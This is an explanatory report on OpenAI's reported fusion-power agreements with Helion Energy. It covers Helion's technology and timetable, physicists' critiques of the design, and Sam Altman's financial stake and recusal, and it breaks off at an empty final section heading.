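# OpenAI's reported talks to buy fusion power from Helion Energy

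## Helion and its first talks with OpenAI in 2024

Press reports since June 2024 describe talks for OpenAI to buy electricity from Helion Energy, a company in Everett, Washington, that is trying to generate power by nuclear fusion. In March 2026 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put the amounts at 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. Court testimony that spring showed the two companies had made agreements in 2024 and in March 2026, but OpenAI has received no power from Helion, whose first commercial plant is still under construction.

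Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also chairman of Helion's board and one of its largest investors when the talks first became public.

### Fusion and Helion's machine

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually forms of hydrogen, into heavier ones such as helium. Today's nuclear plants instead split heavy atoms, a process called fission, which leaves radioactive waste and carries some risk of a meltdown. Fusion powers the sun, where gravity supplies the pressure that forces nuclei together. A machine on Earth can't rely on gravity for this, so it needs higher temperatures. The sun's core is at about 15 million degrees Celsius, while engineers regard about 100 million degrees as the minimum for sustained commercial fusion, according to Fortune (2026).

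After reaching that temperature, a fusion machine must still meet two milestones that are easy to confuse. Scientific breakeven is the point at which a fusion reaction releases at least as much energy as went into the fuel. Net electricity is much harder to achieve, because the machine must produce more electricity than it consumes, including what its magnets, lasers or pumps draw. In December 2022, researchers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California got more energy out of a fusion reaction than their lasers had delivered, but, as Fortune noted a few months later, less than the entire process had used. No private company had reached even scientific breakeven by March 2026, according to Axios.

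Most designs for fusion plants would use the heat of the reaction to boil water and drive a turbine, as coal and fission plants do. Helion wants to generate electricity without steam. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* describes the process in the company's seventh prototype, Polaris, a test machine 19 meters long that does not supply the grid. Banks of capacitors, which store electric charge and can release it very quickly, send a pulse of current through magnets. The pulse forms a ring of plasma (gas so hot that electrons have come loose from their atoms) at each end of the machine. This shape, called a field-reversed configuration, resembles a spinning smoke ring and largely holds itself together, so the machine needs fewer external magnets than the better-known doughnut-shaped reactors. The magnets then fire the two rings at each other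 at up to 1.6 million kilometers per hour. The rings collide, merge and heat up, the magnetic field compresses them further, and the fuel fuses for a fraction of a millisecond.

The hot plasma then expands and pushes outward against the magnetic field that was squeezing it. This changes the field, which should induce an electric current in the coils around the machine. The cycle repeats, so a power plant built on this principle would run in rapid pulses.

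Helion says it can recover over 95 percent of the electricity in this way. The more it recovers, the less energy fusion has to add for a pulse to break even. If a pulse begins with energy E in the plasma, fusion adds an amount F, and the coils recover a share r of the total, the pulse breaks even when r(E + F) equals E, so F must be E(1/r − 1). Polaris can store and deliver 50 megajoules per pulse. If all of that reached the plasma, fusion would have to add only about 2.6 megajoules at 95 percent recovery and about 8.8 at 85 percent. With a steam cycle that turned 40 percent of the energy into electricity, it would have to add 75. David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, told Scientific American that with good recovery "fusion has to do only that [last] little bit."

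The calculation is idealized. It leaves out the energy lost on the way into the plasma and the power used by the rest of the plant, and it assumes that all the fusion energy stays where the magnetic field can capture it. With the most practical fuel, a mixture of the hydrogen isotopes deuterium and tritium, most of the energy leaves with neutrons, which have no electric charge and so do not push on the field. Helion therefore ultimately wants to use deuterium and helium-3, which produce fewer energetic neutrons but need about 200 million degrees, and helium-3 is very scarce. Troy Carter, who directs the fusion division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, considers direct recovery a real advantage for Helion "if they can do that." Helion says Polaris reached 150 million degrees in early 2026, but the company has published no results that confirm net electricity.

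### Selling electricity before there is a plant

A company in this position can still sign up customers, usually through a power purchase agreement. In this kind of contract, a customer agrees to buy electricity from a producer, often before the plant is built. Developers of wind and solar farms rely on these contracts to borrow money, since lenders can see where the income will come from. Wind and solar are proven technologies, but a fusion company's customer takes the risk that the physics won't work, in addition to the risk of construction delays.

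A power purchase agreement may help Helion considerably. The company has no revenue, so a well-known buyer and a delivery date are among the few commercial facts it can show investors. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, credits the company's bold promises with helping it raise $1.5 billion since 2013. Mathur (2026), in *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*, links the most recent $465 million of that, raised in June 2026, to demand for electricity from AI data centers. The buyer gets an early claim on a new source of power. If it pays only for electricity delivered, as is normal in such contracts, and Helion fails to deliver, the buyer mainly loses time it could have used to arrange another supply.

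Helion announced its first power purchase agreement, with Microsoft, in May 2023, and called it the fusion industry's first. The agreement is a useful comparison for the later deals because it set a quantity, a date and a penalty for failure. Fortune reported at the time that Helion would start supplying Microsoft by 2028 and provide at least 50 megawatts within a year of that, or pay a financial penalty. A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a plant produces electricity or a customer uses it; a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Fifty megawatts is small for a power station. Fortune compared it with the last large coal-fired plant built in the United States, at over 900 MW, and with the 1.2 GW of clean energy that Microsoft had bought in the previous year.

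Accounts differ on what would trigger the penalty. Fortune linked it to the 50 MW. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, wrote in 2024 that Helion had to start generating electricity on a set schedule or pay. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, said at a conference in 2026 that the contract requires the plant to "be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028." Neuhauser, who reported her remark, could not establish whether connecting to the grid also means supplying electricity, and Microsoft declined to comment. None of these accounts gives the size of the penalty.

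Helion is building the 50 MW plant, called Orion, in Malaga, Washington, and no longer expects it to reach full power in 2028. According to Fortune, the contract includes a one-year grace period, which would allow for some of that delay.

Opinions of the deal divided sharply from the start. Robert Rosner, a theoretical physicist at the University of Chicago, called it "the most audacious thing I've ever heard." Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company would not have signed if it were not "optimistic that engineering advances are gaining momentum," which expresses confidence in the field's direction but does not predict that Helion will deliver. Bloomberg reported in *Altman’s $3.7 Billion Fusion Startup Leaves Scientists Puzzled*, published in July 2024, that the agreement surprised some of Helion's own staff.

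Four months after the Microsoft announcement, Helion made a larger and looser agreement with the steelmaker Nucor. Nucor invested $35 million in Helion and agreed to work with it on a 500 MW fusion plant for a steel mill, with a target of 2030. Reports describe a joint development project and mention no penalty. Within a few months, Helion had gone from planning a 50 MW plant to planning a 500 MW one, though none of its machines had yet produced net electricity.

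### Altman's role and the report of June 2024

Altman has been involved with Helion almost since it was founded. He recruited it in 2014 for Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he then ran, and in 2015 he invested in it and became its chairman. In 2021 he contributed $375 million of a $500 million funding round, which Axios described in 2024 as his largest personal investment. He told an interviewer in 2023 that Helion was the other thing he spent a lot of time on besides OpenAI, and he told the Wall Street Journal that he visited at least once a month.

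Altman also argued in public that the AI industry would need what Helion was trying to make. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, he said of the future of AI, "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough" in energy, and named fusion or radically cheaper solar power with storage as the candidates. He could hold that view sincerely and still profit if others came to share it, and the Journal's reporters were interested in the potential profit.

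On June 3, 2024, *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich* (Jin, Dotan and Hagey, 2024), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was discussing a deal to buy "vast quantities of electricity to provide power for data centers" from Helion. Helion was one of many companies described in the article that Altman had invested in and that did business with OpenAI. Altman had an interest on both sides of the deal, as Helion's chairman and OpenAI's chief executive, and had recused himself from the talks.

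The report gave no amount, price or delivery date. "Vast quantities" could mean the output of a few plants of Orion's size or several hundred, and the outlets that covered the story in the following weeks added no figure. Helion did not confirm the talks. A spokesperson told GeekWire on the day the report was published that the company had no new customer announcements to share, which could be true whether the talks were progressing or had stalled.

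Helion was still building Polaris, which it expected to produce electricity before the end of 2024, and was not close to having large amounts of power to sell. Bloomberg reported that the company had set an October 14 date for completing the machine and had promised every employee $50,000 in cash and $50,000 in stock options for meeting it. Some employees doubted in private messages that Polaris would run by the end of the year. "It doesn't sound feasible," one wrote. Outside scientists had little information to judge by, because Helion had published a modeling paper in 2023 without experimental data. Kirtley responded that the company had set out to build a reactor and learned more by building quickly than by doing a great deal of simulation first.

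Money, too, depended on the prototype's progress. Helion had raised $612 million in venture capital by then, according to GeekWire, and investors had promised a further $1.8 billion if it met its deadlines. (Bloomberg put the conditional sum at $1.7 billion.)

### What became of the talks

The public learned nothing more for almost two years. The outcome emerged in a federal court in Oakland, California, in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawyer questioned Altman under oath about his investments. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing Altman and the company.

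The talks led to an agreement, which Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) dates to 2024 and describes as intended to secure future energy for OpenAI. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" and had not signed it. He said that OpenAI had never bought or received any power from Helion, and that the agreement gave it "the opportunity to do that in the future," as GeekWire transcribed his words from the court's audio stream. According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*, OpenAI could buy the energy if Helion succeeded in developing its technology.

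Reuters, GeekWire and WIRED do not establish whether the agreement binds either company. Altman's word "opportunity" would suit a non-binding agreement, which is a signed statement of intended terms that neither side is legally obliged to carry out. It would equally suit an option, a contract under which OpenAI may buy or decline but Helion has to sell if asked. The difference matters to Helion's other customers because an option would give OpenAI an enforceable claim on the output of plants that do not yet exist. None of the three outlets reports an amount, a price or a delivery date, or suggests terms comparable to the 50 MW, the 2028 start and the penalty in Microsoft's contract. On the testimony alone, the 2024 agreement looks like a much weaker commitment than Microsoft's, though the full text could show otherwise.

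Altman also testified at the trial that he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion in late 2022, about eighteen months before the Journal's report and some months before Microsoft signed, and that he had vouched for it as a good deal. Shivon Zilis, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023, later testified in the same trial that she remembered a proposal for a large supply agreement with Helion from her time there. She found it "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology," according to Local News Matters (2026). Given the dates, Zilis and Altman were probably speaking of the same initiative, and the 2024 agreement probably grew out of it, but the court reporting does not explicitly connect them. It also does not give the month of the signing. If Jin and colleagues were right that the parties were still negotiating on June 3, 2024, they signed later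 that year.

Altman also told the court that he knew of a second agreement between OpenAI and Helion, from March 2026, but was not familiar with its details.

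## The March 2026 terms and whether Helion could meet them

On March 23, 2026, the same month as that second agreement, Axios reported that OpenAI was in "advanced talks" to buy electricity from Helion, citing one unnamed person "familiar with the situation." The person said that OpenAI could secure a guaranteed share of Helion's production, initially 12.5 percent, and that the talks centered on the equivalent of 5 GW by 2030 and 50 GW by 2035. The two sides were discussing the basic framework of an agreement, and many conditions remained open, including where Helion would produce the power. OpenAI declined to comment.

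Even the smaller amount is 100 times what Microsoft ordered and 25 times the 200 MW that Google has agreed to buy from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts rival of Helion. GeekWire compared the figures with the 6.8 GW capacity of the Grand Coulee Dam, the largest hydroelectric plant in the United States.

The technology news site TechCrunch called the deal early-stage in an article that BusinessGhana also ran as *Helion in talks with OpenAi*. A deal can be early-stage even if the companies are close to agreeing on a framework, because they may still be far from a contract that fixes a price and a site.

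### What the companies signed

Altman did not tell the court whether the March 2026 agreement was the framework that Axios had described, though the dates make it likely that it was. Helion's statements suggest that the agreement left many terms unsettled. Responding to the testimony, a spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from "a potential deal between Helion and OpenAI," an odd description of a finished purchase contract. In June, Mathur still wrote that the two companies were starting to explore working together "at significant scale."

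The Wall Street Journal reportedly described OpenAI's position in April as a right to buy up to 50 GW. If that is correct, 50 GW is a maximum, and OpenAI could decline the power. A buyer gives up little by agreeing to a high maximum, so the figure would be weak evidence of how much electricity either company expects OpenAI to buy.

### How many machines the terms would require

Helion says each of its commercial machines will generate 50 MW, so 5 GW would take 100 machines and 50 GW would take 1,000. These are minimums, because they assume OpenAI gets everything Helion produces. If OpenAI's 5 GW is 12.5 percent of production, Helion would need eight times as many machines, which is how TechCrunch arrived at 800 by 2030 and another 7,200 by 2035.

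| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's amount | 5 GW | 50 GW |
| Machines, if OpenAI takes all the output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Helion's total output, if OpenAI takes 12.5 percent | 40 GW | 400 GW |
| Machines, if OpenAI takes 12.5 percent | 800 | 8,000 |

The figure of 8,000 machines depends on OpenAI's share staying at 12.5 percent. Axios described that as the initial share, so it might grow. If OpenAI took half of Helion's production in 2035, 2,000 machines would be enough. The source may also have meant the gigawatts as a goal and only the share as a guarantee. That would protect Helion if it fell behind, because it would owe OpenAI only 12.5 percent of whatever it produced.

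If Helion installed the first of these machines as soon as Orion starts running, at the end of 2028, it would have to complete about one a week to reach 100 by the end of 2030, or more than one a day to reach 800. Over the following five years, it would have to complete one every two days in the smaller case and about four a day in the larger.

Machines with 50 GW of capacity, running for all 8,760 hours of a year, would produce 438 terawatt-hours (TWh). The United States uses a little over 4,000 TWh a year, so OpenAI would use the equivalent of about a tenth of the country's consumption. If that were 12.5 percent of Helion's output, Helion would produce 400 GW, or about 3,500 TWh a year, and would need other customers for the remaining seven-eighths. A constant 12.5 percent share is therefore hard to believe for 2035, however well the technology works, and the lower machine counts are a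 more reasonable test of the terms.

### What Polaris has done so far

Helion's prototype, Polaris, started operating at the end of 2024 and began running on deuterium and tritium (D-T) in January 2026. The following month, Helion (2026) announced that the machine had produced measurable fusion from this fuel, a first for a private company. It also reported a temperature of 150 million degrees, up from 100 million in the previous prototype, Trenta. Ryan McBride, a plasma physicist at the University of Michigan who reviewed diagnostic data for the company, said he saw "evidence of D-T fusion" and of the temperature. Jean Paul Allain, who runs fusion research at the US Department of Energy, also saw data and called the progress strong.

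Helion chose which comments to print in its announcement, but they still make it hard to doubt that Polaris produces very hot plasma and some fusion. The announcement gives no figure for the fusion energy produced or the electricity recovered per pulse, and a power plant depends on both.

Helion had originally promised net electricity from Polaris as early as 2024, when nearly every other fusion developer was aiming for the 2030s or later. In July 2025, a spokesperson said the company was on track to generate electricity from Polaris later that year (S&P Global, *Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant*, 2025). Neuhauser found that by September 2026, Helion had changed its stated goal for Polaris from producing "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion." Helion wrote on its website that the old term had "created more confusion than clarity," although fusion companies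 commonly use it and its meaning is simple enough.

The new goal is much easier to reach. Helion explains in the FAQ on its *Contact us* page that it measures the voltage of its capacitors before and after each pulse. The "key proof point" is that some of the energy returning to a group of capacitors came from the plasma expanding because of fusion, not just from the current that the circuit would have returned anyway. A pulse that used 50 megajoules and returned 45, a net loss of 5, could pass this test if fusion had contributed a small part of the 45.

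Axios's source also said that Helion believed it was about to reach scientific breakeven. That matters less for Helion than for its competitors. With the recovery Helion hopes for, a machine could produce net electricity well short of scientific breakeven, as Helion's *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* argues. But a machine with poor recovery could pass scientific breakeven and still consume more electricity than it produced, so reaching it would not settle whether Helion has power to sell.

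### Orion's timetable

Until 2026, Helion's public timetable for Orion followed the terms of its deal with Microsoft. About a year after that deal, Andrew Proffitt of Helion said in a webinar summarized by Commercial Fusion that the plant would "start delivering electrons in 2028" and reach 50 MW in 2029. World Nuclear News' *Helion begins work on fusion power plant* gives the same plan. When work on the site began in July 2025, Helion (2025) said it was still on track to deliver electricity to Microsoft by 2028.

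During 2026 Helion removed from its website the prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028. Helion's *The world's first fusion power plant* now gives "initial operations beginning in 2028," without defining initial operations. Helion now expects full power no earlier than 2029 or 2030, so it may come on time or about a year later than previously planned. That possible delay is less important than the fact that the website no longer commits Helion to producing any electricity in 2028.

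Even if Orion reaches full power by 2030, it will supply only one percent of the 5 GW in the Axios report, and Microsoft has already contracted for that power. The rest would have to come from plants that had no site in March 2026. Orion needs about three years from the start of site work to initial operations. If the new plants took as long, Helion would have to break ground around the end of 2027 and order parts for at least a hundred machines before Orion had run at all.

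Other timetables in the field are slower. Commonwealth plans to switch on its prototype in 2027 and build a 400 MW plant in Virginia in the early 2030s, according to Fortune. Carter, the Oak Ridge fusion director, thinks a pilot plant in the 2030s is feasible. Delivering 5 GW by 2030 is not realistic given Helion's own schedule for Orion.

### Disputes over the physics

The 2035 date leaves more time for construction, but this helps only if the machines can produce net electricity. Two papers published in 2026 question whether they can.

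Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, concluded that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude," though he said he was on the pessimistic side about getting electricity from any company's reactor. His paper is very probably *The Challenge for Adiabatically Heated FRC Based D-He Fusion* (2026), which covers machines that run on deuterium and helium-3 and, like Helion's, heat a field-reversed configuration by compressing it.

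Part of the problem is time. A magnetic field of a given strength can hold only so much pressure, which limits the fuel's density and therefore how fast it fuses. For peak fields below 25 tesla, the paper puts the necessary confinement time, a measure of how long the plasma holds its energy, at more than 10 milliseconds. The reaction in Helion's machine lasts a fraction of a millisecond.

The paper also finds that most of the magnetic energy goes into the field in the empty space around the plasma and does not heat the fuel, which makes it harder to break even. In a 50-megajoule pulse with 95 percent recovery, fusion has to add 2.6 megajoules, however much of the energy reaches the plasma. If only a fifth reached it (a share chosen for illustration), the plasma would hold 10 megajoules and fusion would have to add 26 percent to that, instead of the 5 percent needed if all the energy reached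 it. With the same share and 85 percent recovery, fusion would have to add 88 percent, which is close to scientific breakeven.

Helion says the energy in the field isn't lost, because it returns when the field relaxes. In its response to the criticism, the company argues that its design can recover electrical energy much more efficiently than historically estimated. It could largely settle this part of the dispute by publishing measurements of how much energy returns to the capacitors after each pulse.

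Karl Lackner of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics in Germany and his group challenge a different assumption in Kirtley (2023), the modeling paper that Helion's chief executive wrote with Richard Milroy, a scientist at the company. The paper's projected energy gains depend on the ions, the nuclei that fuse, staying far hotter than the electrons around them. Electrons don't fuse, but they take up part of the pressure that the magnets can hold, and hot electrons radiate energy away. Keeping them cool therefore leaves more pressure and energy for the ions. But ions and electrons collide, which evens out their temperatures. Lackner's group argues that accounting for this makes the requirements "much more demanding" than Helion's analysis suggests.

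Helion replied to Scientific American that the ions only have to stay hotter than the electrons long enough for the pulse to produce fusion and recover the energy. The company had similarly claimed in a conference abstract, *Fundamental theory of sub-ignition heating mechanisms in thermonuclear field reversed configuration systems*, that pulsed compression can keep ions and electrons at different temperatures.

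This reply creates a difficulty with the first paper. A shorter pulse gives the ions less time to cool, but it also gives the fuel less time to fuse, and Nicolas's objection is that there would be too little fusion. Hotter ions would fuse faster and make up some of the difference, but experiments would have to show whether that is enough.

Speed is also central to the criticism from John Slough, a Helion co-founder whose research led to the design and who has since split with the company. He told Scientific American that firing the plasma rings together so fast, and then compressing them, drives instabilities that cause a "catastrophic" loss of magnetic flux before enough fusion can happen. He also considers switching to deuterium and helium-3 fuel physically implausible in this kind of machine. Kirtley says Slough is using "dated" one-dimensional models that don't account for how fast the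 pulses are, and that many instabilities "do not have enough time to grow."

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Helion or its critics are right. "They don't publish, and that's a stance they take," Carter said of Helion. The critics are working from theory and the little the company has released, so they could be wrong about its machine. But the 50 GW in the Axios report depends on Helion being right on each of these points, and the company has not published the measurements that would show that it is.

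### Factory production and the proposed federal award

If the physics works, Helion intends to reach large volumes by building modular generators on production lines and shipping them to customers. Unlike building each power station as a separate construction project, factory production can improve a design and lower its cost through repetition. Helion employs about 600 people, more of them technicians than scientists, and makes its own capacitors. It is preparing an assembly facility near Orion and plans to spend part of the money it raised in June on more manufacturing capacity.

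The quantities are still daunting. Polaris needs enough capacitors to fill 150 shipping containers. If a commercial machine needed as many, a hundred machines would take 15,000 containers. The parts also have to last. To average 50 MW, a machine that gained 5 megajoules of electricity per pulse, again an illustrative figure, would have to fire ten times a second, or about 315 million times a year. Helion has already had to replace research-grade switches with solid-state ones that can survive hundreds of millions of pulses.

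The US government may pay for some of this development. In October 2026 the Commerce Department announced letters of intent with four companies for research awards under the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes the American semiconductor industry. Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) lists Helion's award at up to $175 million, the largest of the four, and Commonwealth's at up to $85 million. Helion's award would fund the development of American-made chips that handle its machine's huge electrical pulses more efficiently, according to Stiffler's *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award* (2026). Helion says only overseas manufacturers currently make semiconductors with the performance it needs.

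According to EconoTimes' *Helion Seeks Up to $175 Million in Federal Chip Funding* (2026), Kirtley told TechCrunch that halving the losses in the power electronics could double the system's output. Taken literally, this means the losses consume two-thirds of the energy that fusion adds, if output is that energy minus the losses. Better chips could then greatly reduce the number of machines Helion has to build, but recovering slightly less energy than planned could leave it with little electricity to sell.

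The award was not final as of October 23, because Helion and the Commerce Department still had to sign a definitive agreement. Neither had given a date for it. Under the proposed terms, Helion would add $50 million of private money, and the government would receive a non-voting minority stake that Helion values at $175 million. The work would cover research, chip design and production tooling, and would take place in Everett and, with an industry partner, in Burlington, Vermont. It would begin no more than about four years before the first delivery date in the Axios report.

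## Altman's stake in Helion, his recusal and his departure from its board

Altman runs OpenAI, which would buy Helion's electricity, and owns about a third of Helion. He confirmed the size of his holding under cross-examination on May 12, 2026, GeekWire reported, and disclosures in the case valued it at about $1.65 billion in late 2025. Outsiders could only guess at the stake's value before the trial. The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* (2026) noted that earlier reports had put it at about $375 million, the amount Altman invested in a single funding round in 2021.

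Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. His stake in Helion was by far the most valuable of those Reuters named, ahead of a $633 million stake in the payments company Stripe.

Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, and his salary there was $66,000 in 2024, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). Chief executives usually own shares in their company, so they lose money if it overpays a supplier. If OpenAI paid Helion $100 million more than its power was worth, Altman's share of Helion's gain would be roughly $30 million, and he would have no direct shareholding in OpenAI to lose value. His reputation and job still depend on OpenAI doing well, and the arithmetic doesn't show that he would favor Helion. But it makes the rules for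 keeping him out of the decision more important than they would be for an executive with a large OpenAI stake.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also owns part of Helion, according to Techzine's report on his testimony, *Musk wanted Tesla to acquire OpenAI*. But he agreed in court that his stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion, so a deal that was bad for OpenAI would probably cost him more than he gained. Musk's lawyers questioned Brockman's independence because in 2017 Altman gave him a stake in Altman's family office, which manages Altman's private investments. The stake was worth $10 million, according to The American Bazaar.

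### Leaving Helion's board

On March 23, 2026, the day Axios reported the talks, Altman announced on X that he had left Helion's board. Lamba (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership*, reported that Altman said he could not keep both roles while the companies explored working together. He would keep his financial interest and stay out of the negotiations. Business Today quoted his post: "From a governance perspective, this will make things easier for both companies."

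As Helion's chairman, Altman had a duty to protect Helion's interests, and as a director and chief executive of OpenAI he had the same duty to OpenAI. Nobody can fulfill both duties when the two companies are negotiating a price. Leaving Helion's board ended that conflict, but he still had a financial one because he kept his shares. Someone who owns a third of a company also normally has a large say in electing its directors, even if he isn't on the board.

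Altman had also stepped down as chairman of Oklo, a company developing small fission reactors, in April 2025 to "avoid conflict of interest" and to let OpenAI pursue energy deals with it. The Next Web calls the two departures an identical pattern, but later court testimony showed that their timing differed. OpenAI made its first agreement with Helion in 2024, more than a year before Altman stepped down as Helion's chairman. He was also chairman in 2023, when Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors, agreed to buy Helion's power.

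The 2024 agreement was not yet public when Altman left Helion's board. A Helion spokesperson told Reuters that day that the company had "not made any new customer announcements" beyond its deals with Microsoft and Nucor. This was accurate, since Helion had never announced the agreement, but it did not indicate that the agreement existed.

### What recusal covered

Recusal means withdrawing from a decision because of a personal interest in its outcome. How much it protects a company depends on when the decision is considered to begin. When Molo asked Altman what his recusal from OpenAI's dealings with Helion meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms."

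Under that definition, he could propose Helion as a supplier and argue for it, as he did with OpenAI's board in late 2022, provided that others made the final choice. His March 2026 post described a broader recusal that covered the negotiations themselves. The two descriptions may apply to different periods, since the post was about future talks.

Altman's testimony about Reddit shows that he thought a recused executive could still take part in negotiations. He owned a stake in the social media company worth more than $600 million when it went public in 2024, and he took part in negotiating its content deal with OpenAI that year. Molo called this an "obvious conflict." Altman replied that the board had decided to approve any final terms itself and that other people had been in the room with him. "This was a well-discussed standard corporate recusal," he said, according to Reuters. He also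 testified that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to participate because he had the most context.

A board can reasonably use what a conflicted executive knows, as long as it understands his interest and makes up its own mind. Testimony from Shivon Zilis, the former director who had disliked the Helion proposal, partly supports Altman on this. Local News Matters reported that the board knew of his and Brockman's interests in Helion and that neither man voted on the proposal. But Zilis also counted the episode among those that made her worry about Altman's candor, and said the discussions lacked "candor" and "substance" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*). A director could know that Altman owned Helion shares and still think she had heard too little about whether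 its machine would work.

Zilis has four children with Musk and was a plaintiff in the lawsuit until she dropped her claims. OpenAI's lawyers portrayed her as Musk's ally inside the company. That is a reason to treat her impressions of Altman with caution. Her account of the disclosure and the vote is easier to trust because it helped the side she had once sued.

Other directors had complained that they knew too little about Altman's investments in general. Some of those who voted to fire him in November 2023 felt they could not tell how he might gain from deals he was making for OpenAI. After he returned, a new board tightened the rules and created an audit committee to review conflicts. OpenAI never published the details, so outsiders can't check whether Altman's definition of recusal matches the company's.

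### The proposed investment of $500 million

On April 16, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had proposed that OpenAI buy a stake in Helion. According to Business Today's summary of the report, Helion hoped to raise $1 billion, and Altman wanted OpenAI to provide about half of it in a deal that would have valued Helion at around $35 billion. Helion was running low on cash and had fallen behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough.

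Altman had recused himself from the formal decision, but employees who reviewed the proposal knew that it came from their chief executive. Some doubted that Helion's technology would work. Some stayed out of an internal channel set up to discuss the investment because they feared their messages could become evidence in a lawsuit. If the Journal was right about this, the conflict of interest did some harm before anyone made a decision, since people with doubts had a reason not to write them down.

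The Journal also reported that Altman asked SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, to back Helion while SoftBank was finalizing a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, handled the resulting deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. SoftBank may have liked Helion on its merits, but it also had an obvious reason to stay on good terms with Altman. A recusal inside OpenAI would not have covered a request he made to another company.

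OpenAI turned the investment down, which is good evidence for Altman's defenders because it shows that people there could refuse him on a matter worth billions of dollars to him personally. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, called Altman "transparent" in court and said Altman had recused himself from the Helion discussions, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. Altman said he had stayed out of the 2024 agreement on both sides and had not signed it. When Musk's lawyers attacked his credibility more generally, he answered, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

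Helion's spokesperson described Altman to GeekWire as a longtime champion of the company, repeated that he had recused himself, and said he had left the board "to allow the companies to explore future partnerships." In these statements, the spokesperson did not address the proposal to invest. Altman could have made the proposal and still recused himself from the final decision, so his defenders and the Journal could both be right about the facts.

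### Whether dealing with OpenAI raised Helion's value

OpenAI has bought no shares in Helion and no power from it. Altman could still have gained if an agreement with OpenAI, even one that did not oblige it to buy anything, made other investors willing to pay more for Helion's shares. Luciano-Adams reported that Brockman testified the Helion deal was a "non-binding" roadmap for future agreements, but did not make clear whether Brockman meant the 2024 agreement or the one from March 2026.

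Helion cited its contract with OpenAI to prospective investors, according to Business Today's summary of the Journal's report. By then Helion had lowered its fundraising target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion. In June it announced that it had raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, almost three times its value in January 2025. Stiffler (2026) reported in *Helion funding round grows to $500M* that the company added $35 million in September.

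The table shows the rough value of Altman's stake at each price, assuming that he neither bought nor sold shares, that their price rose in line with the company's valuation, and that the $1.65 billion disclosed at the trial reflected the January 2025 price.

| | Amount raised or sought | Helion's valuation | Altman's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $425 million | $5.4 billion | $1.65 billion |
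| Altman's proposal, not carried out | $1 billion | about $35 billion | about $10 billion |
| Target reported in April 2026 | $250 million | $15 billion | about $4.5 billion |
| June 2026 | $465 million | $15.5 billion | about $4.6 billion |

On these assumptions, the stake gained about $3 billion between January 2025 and June 2026. If the OpenAI agreements accounted for only a tenth of that, they would have been worth $300 million to Altman. The gain is on paper until he sells, but he may be able to borrow against it before then. He has pledged start-up shares as collateral for a JPMorgan line of credit, which he uses to make further investments, though Business Today does not specify whether the pledged shares include Helion's.

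The timing only partly helps identify what caused the rise in Helion's valuation. OpenAI made its first agreement with Helion before investors valued Helion at $5.4 billion, so that agreement alone can't easily explain the later rise, unless investors learned of it only afterward. The March 2026 agreement fits better, since it came three months before the new valuation. But Helion had announced Polaris's fusion results only a month earlier, and they fit the timing just as well.

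When Helion (2026) announced the round, it credited progress on Polaris and Orion and did not mention OpenAI. Brandon Reeves, a partner at new investor Lux Capital, said power capacity was becoming "central to AI and industrial competitiveness." Rising demand for power would have helped Helion even without an agreement with OpenAI, but a possible OpenAI order is part of that demand, so the two explanations overlap.

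Investors nearly tripled Helion's valuation despite the delay in getting net electricity from Polaris. They may have cared more about the fusion results and the market for power, or been reassured by OpenAI's interest.

Thrive Capital, the venture firm that led the round, is also a major investor in OpenAI and has close ties to Altman. The lead investor usually negotiates the price, so a firm with an interest in both companies probably set it. However, Thrive would lose its own money by overpaying, and investors such as Lux and Bill Ford, the executive chairman of Ford Motor Company, joined the same round.

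The OpenAI agreement probably helped, since Helion used it to attract investors, but nobody outside the negotiations can say by how much. OpenAI rejected the $35 billion proposal and no investor is known to have paid that price, so the drop from $35 billion to $15 billion doesn't measure the agreement's effect.

The US government may also soon have a financial interest in Helion, because the proposed research award would give it shares. Stenlund (2026) noted in *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* that Helion's backers also include investors with ties to President Donald Trump.

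### The end of the trial and the official inquiries

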